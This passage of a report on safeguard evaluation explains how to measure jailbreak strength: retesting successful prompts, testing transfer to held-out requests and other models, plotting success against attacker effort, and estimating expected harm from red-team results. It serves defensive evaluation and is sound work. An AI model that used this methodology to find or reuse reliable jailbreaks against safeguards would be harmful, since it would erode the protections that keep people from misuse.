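| Most harmful reply available | The first harmful reply is as bad as it gets | Too optimistic, since later replies may help more |
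| Total help from continued use | One reply is all the attacker gets | Too optimistic unless bans or monitoring stop the attacker |

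## How could an evaluation measure attack strength, and at what cost?

An evaluator can stop searching once a prompt gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, then measure the attack's strength by testing that prompt further. These tests take little effort compared with the search because they don't require writing or optimising a new attack.

### A protocol

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must withstand and from whom. The evaluator then chooses a judge, a budget and the sampling settings, sets some requests aside, and proceeds as follows:

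1. Search for an attack on each remaining request, up to a fixed number of attempts, and record the attempt that first succeeds.
2. Send each successful prompt 20 more times in fresh conversations, leaving the original success out of the count.
3. Score the replies with a judge whose errors are known from human labels, and report each prompt's mean and best scores.
4. Try the prompts on the requests set aside and on other models.
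5. Keep searching on a random sample of the broken requests, to see whether stronger prompts turn up.
6. Plot the results against the attacker's effort.

The original success doesn't count in step 2 because the evaluator chose the prompt for that success, which may have been luck. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They sampled each of 150 small models 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, then used half of the replies to pick the prompts that worked best on a model and the other half to measure how well those prompts worked.

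Retests also expose some of the judge's mistakes, since a prompt that fails all 20 retests may never have worked. But they won't expose the error if the judge misreads a certain kind of reply as a success every time, so the evaluator still needs human labels. In Chang and colleagues' evaluation, the average non-refusal rate was 53% according to the judge and 28% after a manual check.

Their results also show why step 4 includes other models. A prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one model was that reliable in 75% of cases on a model that differed only in the order of its later training examples, and in 61% of cases on a model from a separate pretraining run on the same data. The best of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in example order and 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs. These models had at most 1 billion weights,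 and larger ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who retrains a model from scratch shouldn't assume that the old results apply.

| Step | Error it corrects |
|---|---|
| Record the attempt of the first success | Comparing results from different budgets |
| Resend the prompt | Mistaking a lucky success for a reliable attack, or the reverse |
| Report mean and best scores from a validated judge | Counting useless replies as harm, or all harmful replies as equal |
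| Try held-out requests and other models | Assuming that the attack works everywhere, or only where it was found |
| Continue the search on a sample | Taking the first prompt found for the strongest available |
| Plot results against effort | Ranking models at one arbitrary budget |

### A worked budget

If an evaluator tests 100 requests with at most 50 attempts each, the search takes at most 5,000 queries. If the evaluator finds a successful prompt for 40 of the requests, retesting each of those prompts 20 times adds 800 queries, or 16% of that maximum.

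The search uses fewer than 5,000 queries if it stops at each first success. If the 40 requests break on attempt 15 on average, they take 600 queries and the unbroken requests take 3,000. The 1,400 queries saved are enough for most of the other steps.

| Item | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Search, stopping at the first success | 40 × 15 + 60 × 50 | 3,600 |
| Retests | 40 × 20 | 800 |
| Held-out requests, one try each | 40 × 10 | 400 |
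| Two other models, five tries each | 40 × 2 × 5 | 400 |
| Continued search on 10 broken requests | 10 × 35 | 350 |
| Retests of three later successes on each of those 10 | 10 × 3 × 20 | 600 |
| Total | | 6,150 |

The total is 23% more than the number of queries needed to make all 50 attempts on every request. Without the continued search, it would be 5,200 queries, or 4% more. These figures count queries to the models under test, so they overstate how much work retests take relative to attempts. A retest needs one reply and one verdict, while an attempt may also need an attacking model, a long computation or an expert. If an expert spends five minutes on each attempt, the search takes 300 hours of expert time and the retests take none. Checking 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand, at two minutes each, would take about seven hours.

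### How precise are 20 retests?

Twenty retests give only a rough estimate of one prompt's reuse probability, especially near 50%.

| Successes in 20 retests | 95% confidence interval for the reuse probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–16% |
| 2 | 3–30% |
| 10 | 30–70% |
| 18 | 70–97% |
| 20 | 84–100% |

That is enough to distinguish a prompt that rarely works from one that nearly always does, but not a 40% success rate from a 60% one. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way for a prompt that works about half the time takes about 100 retests, or 4,000 queries if all 40 prompts are retested that often.

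The average over many prompts is more precise. Suppose the 40 reuse probabilities average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Retesting each prompt 20 times would give the average for these 40 prompts to within about 3 points. The same retests would estimate the average for all the prompts that such a search might find to within about 10 points, and unlimited retests would only improve this to about 9. An evaluator who wants a better general estimate should therefore test more requests.

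Retests can stop at different points instead of always at 20. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a program that keeps sampling until the range of plausible values is narrower than a chosen width or has stopped shrinking. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, stopping this way would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Scores in the middle of the range needed the most trials.

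Those settings measured average performance on ordinary benchmarks, so the savings may not carry over to the reuse probability of a single prompt. The method also assumes that the order of the trials doesn't matter, which is true when an evaluator resends a fixed prompt but not when an attacker learns from each failure. Stopping early is also risky when successes are rare. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the program delays stopping by treating the range as five times as wide. In *Optimal stopping*, its article on the tool, AISI explains that the purpose of a test can be to find a single rare success.

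### Plotting results against effort

Recording when an attack first succeeds on each request gives the same kind of curve that minimum-distance attacks give for image classifiers. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ranking of defences can depend on the attack budget. On a standard set of small photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places when the limit on the Euclidean size of the change to each image varied.

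An evaluation can measure effort instead of distance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, because a defence that fails after 100 steps resists better than one that fails after ten, even if accuracy falls to zero for both. For image attacks with no limit on the change, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting the mean or median change needed instead of the success rate. For a jailbreak search, the equivalent is the median number of attempts needed for the first success. In the worked budget, where 40 of 100 requests were jailbroken within 50 attempts, the evaluator can report only that the median is above 50.

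A single budget can be enough if the curve has levelled off. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an agent's score on a test of its abilities at a fixed budget is sufficient for most purposes if the score stops rising early, but less useful if it keeps rising. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that modest limits on computation make agents look less capable than they are. If many of the 40 requests broke between attempts 40 and 50, the attack success rate (ASR) at 50 attempts would also understate what an attacker could do with slightly more attempts. SABER can extend the curve because it accepts a different number of attempts for each request.

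The retests add a second curve to the plot, which counts only requests broken by a prompt that works at least half the time. Suppose 12 of the 40 successful prompts worked in at least half of their retests. At 50 attempts, the ordinary curve is at 40% and the second curve is at 12%. Two models could have the same ordinary curve and very different second curves. Apart from sampling error, the second curve is a lower limit on what an attacker could reach, because a longer search might have found reliable prompts for some of the other 28 broken requests. If the evaluator runs several variants of an attack, both curves should count a request when any variant breaks it, as union coverage does.

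### From effort to expected harm

Neither curve shows how much effort is enough to make a model safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, sets out a way to turn a red team's effort into expected harm. It considers people with little relevant experience who spend weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected harm in a year is

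$$R = a D \int_0^\infty p(t) \, f_T(t) \, dt ,$$

where $a$ is the number of people who try, $D$ is the average damage when one succeeds, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after working for a time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long people keep going before they give up. The developer estimates $R$ with the safeguarded assistant available and again with no assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

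The red team supplies $E(r)$, the time it takes to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. If someone could use $Q$ answers a day from an unprotected assistant, $r$ requests would take $r/Q$ days. Safeguards lengthen this to $r/Q + E(r)$ days:

$$p_{\text{safeguards}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{no safeguards}}(r/Q) .$$

In this model, safeguards don't stop anyone who is patient enough. They reduce harm because some people give up before they succeed.

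As an invented example, suppose that ten people try each year and each success does 1,000 units of damage. Someone who gets answers to at least 100 requests has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gets fewer has no chance. People can use five answers a day, and half of those still trying give up every 20 days. A working day is eight hours.

| | Time spent evading safeguards | Total time | Share still trying | Expected harm |
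|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 20 days | 50% | 500 |
| One jailbreak, found in two hours, works on every request | 0.25 days | 20.25 days | 49.6% | 496 |
| Each request needs its own two-hour search | 25 days | 45 days | 21% | 210 |

The first success comes after two hours in both cases with safeguards, but the safeguards prevent almost none of the harm in one case and more than half of it in the other. If these people would cause 50 units of harm without any assistant, the assistant adds 446 units in the first case and 160 in the second.

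A first-success figure therefore gives only $E(1)$, and only if the evaluator recorded time as well as attempts. Resending the prompt and trying it on held-out requests help show how fast $E(r)$ grows after that. Jailbreak tests cannot measure how many people try, how patient they are or how much damage they would do. Experts on the threat supply those inputs, and also use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate $Q$ and the chance of success without safeguards.

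The red team that Clymer and colleagues describe can submit parts of replies from any number of conversations, and it moves on to the next request once its answer scores high enough. Stopping there loses little information about attack strength, because the evaluator measures the total time for the whole set of requests, and a reusable jailbreak shortens that total by making the later requests faster.

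Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that harm takes many requests over a long period, and they say such a case is hard to make if a few answers could do serious damage.

### Objections to testing beyond the first success

Expert time is increasingly scarce. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. An expert who has broken one request may learn more by moving to an unbroken one than by attacking the first again. That is a good reason to limit continued searches to a small sample or to automated attackers, but not to limit retests, which a script can run. The longer an attack takes to find, the smaller the share of total time that retests take up.

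The effort needed for the first break may also deter attackers. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) argue in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that a system stays secure for longer if attackers need more time, skill and resources to find its weaknesses. This is a reason to measure the first break carefully, and that measurement might be enough if every attacker had to find a jailbreak alone. But people share jailbreaks, so thousands may benefit from one person's effort. Deterrence then depends on whether the shared prompt works reliably and for many requests.

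Even a developer who only needs to fix a weakness has reason to measure it first. One example shows that something is wrong, but Maple and colleagues warn that a patch aimed at the reported version of an attack can miss other variants. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing patches by making several edited versions of a jailbreak and giving them to different members of the red team. To tell whether a patch worked, the developer also needs to know the prompt's reuse probability before the patch. A prompt that used to work 10% of the time would fail 20 retests in a row 12% of the time even without a patch. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%, or five if the prompt used to work half the time.

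One break can also settle a release decision if the rule allows none. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) uses a similarly strict standard, under which an interaction can count as unsafe if any sampled reply looks like a jailbreak. But according to Computer Weekly, AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. If no breaks were allowed, none of those systems could have been released. A developer who accepts some risk needs to know how serious the breaks are.

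The hardest objection to answer is that strong attacks are dangerous to create and keep. Retests produce more harmful replies, even though they don't make an attack stronger, and a thief could use their results, together with those from tests on other models, to see which prompts are worth stealing. Evaluators can reduce the danger by using harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous questions, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, and by keeping scores under an identifier instead of publishing the text. Chang and colleagues released their judge's verdicts in this form and left out the replies. Such records would partly meet Nguyen and colleagues' request that researchers report records of individual attempts. However, nobody can rescore a reply that the evaluator has deleted.

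An evaluator who finds that a prompt also works on another company's model has a duty to warn that company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI support public programmes for reporting such weaknesses but warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. For the most dangerous subjects, an evaluator may reasonably skip the continued search and the tests on other models, and accept a less complete measurement.

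### When to stop at the first success

Stopping altogether at the first success is right when nothing learned afterwards could change the decision, such as when any verified break blocks release or a single correct answer would do most of the harm. In both cases the evaluator should check that the answer is real before stopping. Stopping at the first success is also sensible for a routine comparison of two versions of a model, if the only question is how many requests break within a fixed budget.

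In most other cases, the evaluator can stop searching at the first success and spend a small part of the saved budget on retests. If money is very short, the evaluator can retest each successful prompt just five times, which would add only 200 queries to the worked example. A prompt that works 90% of the time would almost certainly succeed in at least three of the five retests, while one that works 10% of the time would do so less than 1% of the time.
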